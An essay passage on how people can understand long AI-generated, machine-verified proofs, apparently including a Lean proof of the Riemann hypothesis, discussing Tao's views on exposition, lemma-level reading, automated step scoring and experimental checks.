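Tao thinks better writing by AI would not be enough. He finds that AI systems often dwell on trivial points and hurry past the new ideas. In one recent test, experts judged AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems on both correctness and exposition. For seven of the problems, at least one system produced a solution that needed no more than minor revisions. But Tao also worries about proofs that are too polished. Human authors tend to slow down, change notation or apologize where they found the argument hard, so readers can tell where to concentrate. As a young man,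 Tao came to understand how Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through Bourgain's difficult papers.

Tao and Tanya Klowden describe a related danger in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*. An AI system trained only for correctness may write "odorless" proofs, which look like good human ones and pass every check but teach the reader surprisingly little. Human authors usually include some of the reasoning behind a proof, such as why they chose a strategy or where else it might work, but a proof checker does not test for this. Klowden and Tao fear a flood of papers that are correct and new but give neither their authors nor their readers any intuition.

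Tao's rule is that nobody should publish a result they cannot explain in a clear, expert-level talk, and that a proof no human can explain is incomplete even after formal verification. This seems sensible as a rule for journals. If it also applied to releasing code, Alpöge would have had to wait, and Sernau, Rubinstein and the others could not have started work. It would be better to let people release such proofs while making clear that the explanation is still missing.

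### Reading the lemmas and letting a machine check the rest

People can read the statements of a long machine proof's main lemmas, see how these lead to the theorem, and leave the steps in between to a proof checker. In Bassler's terms, they survey the proof globally while the checker handles the local survey. Klowden and Tao note that mathematicians adopted a similar practice after the four-colour theorem, when they began to put long computations into separate, clearly stated lemmas.

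Naskręcki's map shows how this works for the Riemann hypothesis. He had Lean check two of the argument's implications separately, with the hard estimate as an explicit assumption. One is that the Riemann hypothesis follows from the bound on the sums over primes. A reader can study that implication without opening the rest of the code and know exactly what it assumes.

If a reader misunderstands a lemma, she gets a wrong idea of the proof, but the theorem is no less certain, because the kernel does not rely on her reading. But to understand the proof correctly, she has to check the final statement and also check that each important lemma means what its name suggests. Asher's comparison for Fermat's Last Theorem shows that this takes work, since some intermediate results in the code differed from those in the papers.

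A reader can also go deeper wherever she likes. If someone divided the proof into ten steps, each of those into ten more, and so on, seven levels would be enough for all of the roughly 1.5 million declarations that the theorems depend on, and a reader who followed one branch to the bottom would read only about seventy statements. Alpöge's code is not arranged this way. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, another map, reports that the longest chain in which each file imports the next has 203 links. That map uses a program to label each file's area of mathematics, and the labels agree with a language model's reading only about half the time.

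Choosing the right lemmas is the hard part, and a proof checker's kernel cannot do it. In *Proof Perplexity*, Das and Banerjee (2026) try to automate some of this by scoring how unusual each step is compared with Mathlib. They tested the method on Claude's earlier proof that more than two thirds of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line. It picked out an inequality that Anthropic had named as the main new idea. But it also rated 2,032 of the 2,399 steps as highly surprising, including a classical inequality from 1937 that Mathlib did not contain, so it would not save a reader much time.

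A list of lemmas can also hide the whole difficulty of a proof in one item. On the day of Alpöge's release, Alessandro Masullo announced a 940-page proof of the same result, written without AI. McBurnett reports that about ninety people, with AI agents, translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the entire argument rested on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Someone who read only the main lemmas and trusted Masullo for the rest could have thought she understood why the hypothesis was true, so it is safe to skip the details only when a checker has verified them.

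For some proofs, people can get a feeling for the hard step by experiment. In *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport*, Scardicchio and Sondhi (2026) examined a difficult proof by other researchers about how disorder can block the flow of heat in a chain of quantum particles. They ran the proof's central construction on a computer for chains of up to 32 particles. In the cases they could compare, it succeeded at least a million times as often as the proof guarantees. The experiment covers only small systems, so it cannot replace the proof, but physicists can see from it that the mechanism is real and how cautious the estimates are. Scardicchio and Sondhi recommend this kind of "human friendly" check for AI-generated proofs as well.

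The mixed method gives people as much understanding as the lemmas allow. For the four-colour theorem, the lemmas let readers understand the whole plan of the proof, and few would want to read the remaining cases. In the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the machine's part still includes the main estimate, the step mathematicians most want to understand. Readers of Naskręcki's map can learn why the bound on the sums over primes implies the hypothesis, but they won't have a full explanation of why the bound holds until somebody finds lemmas that make it clear.
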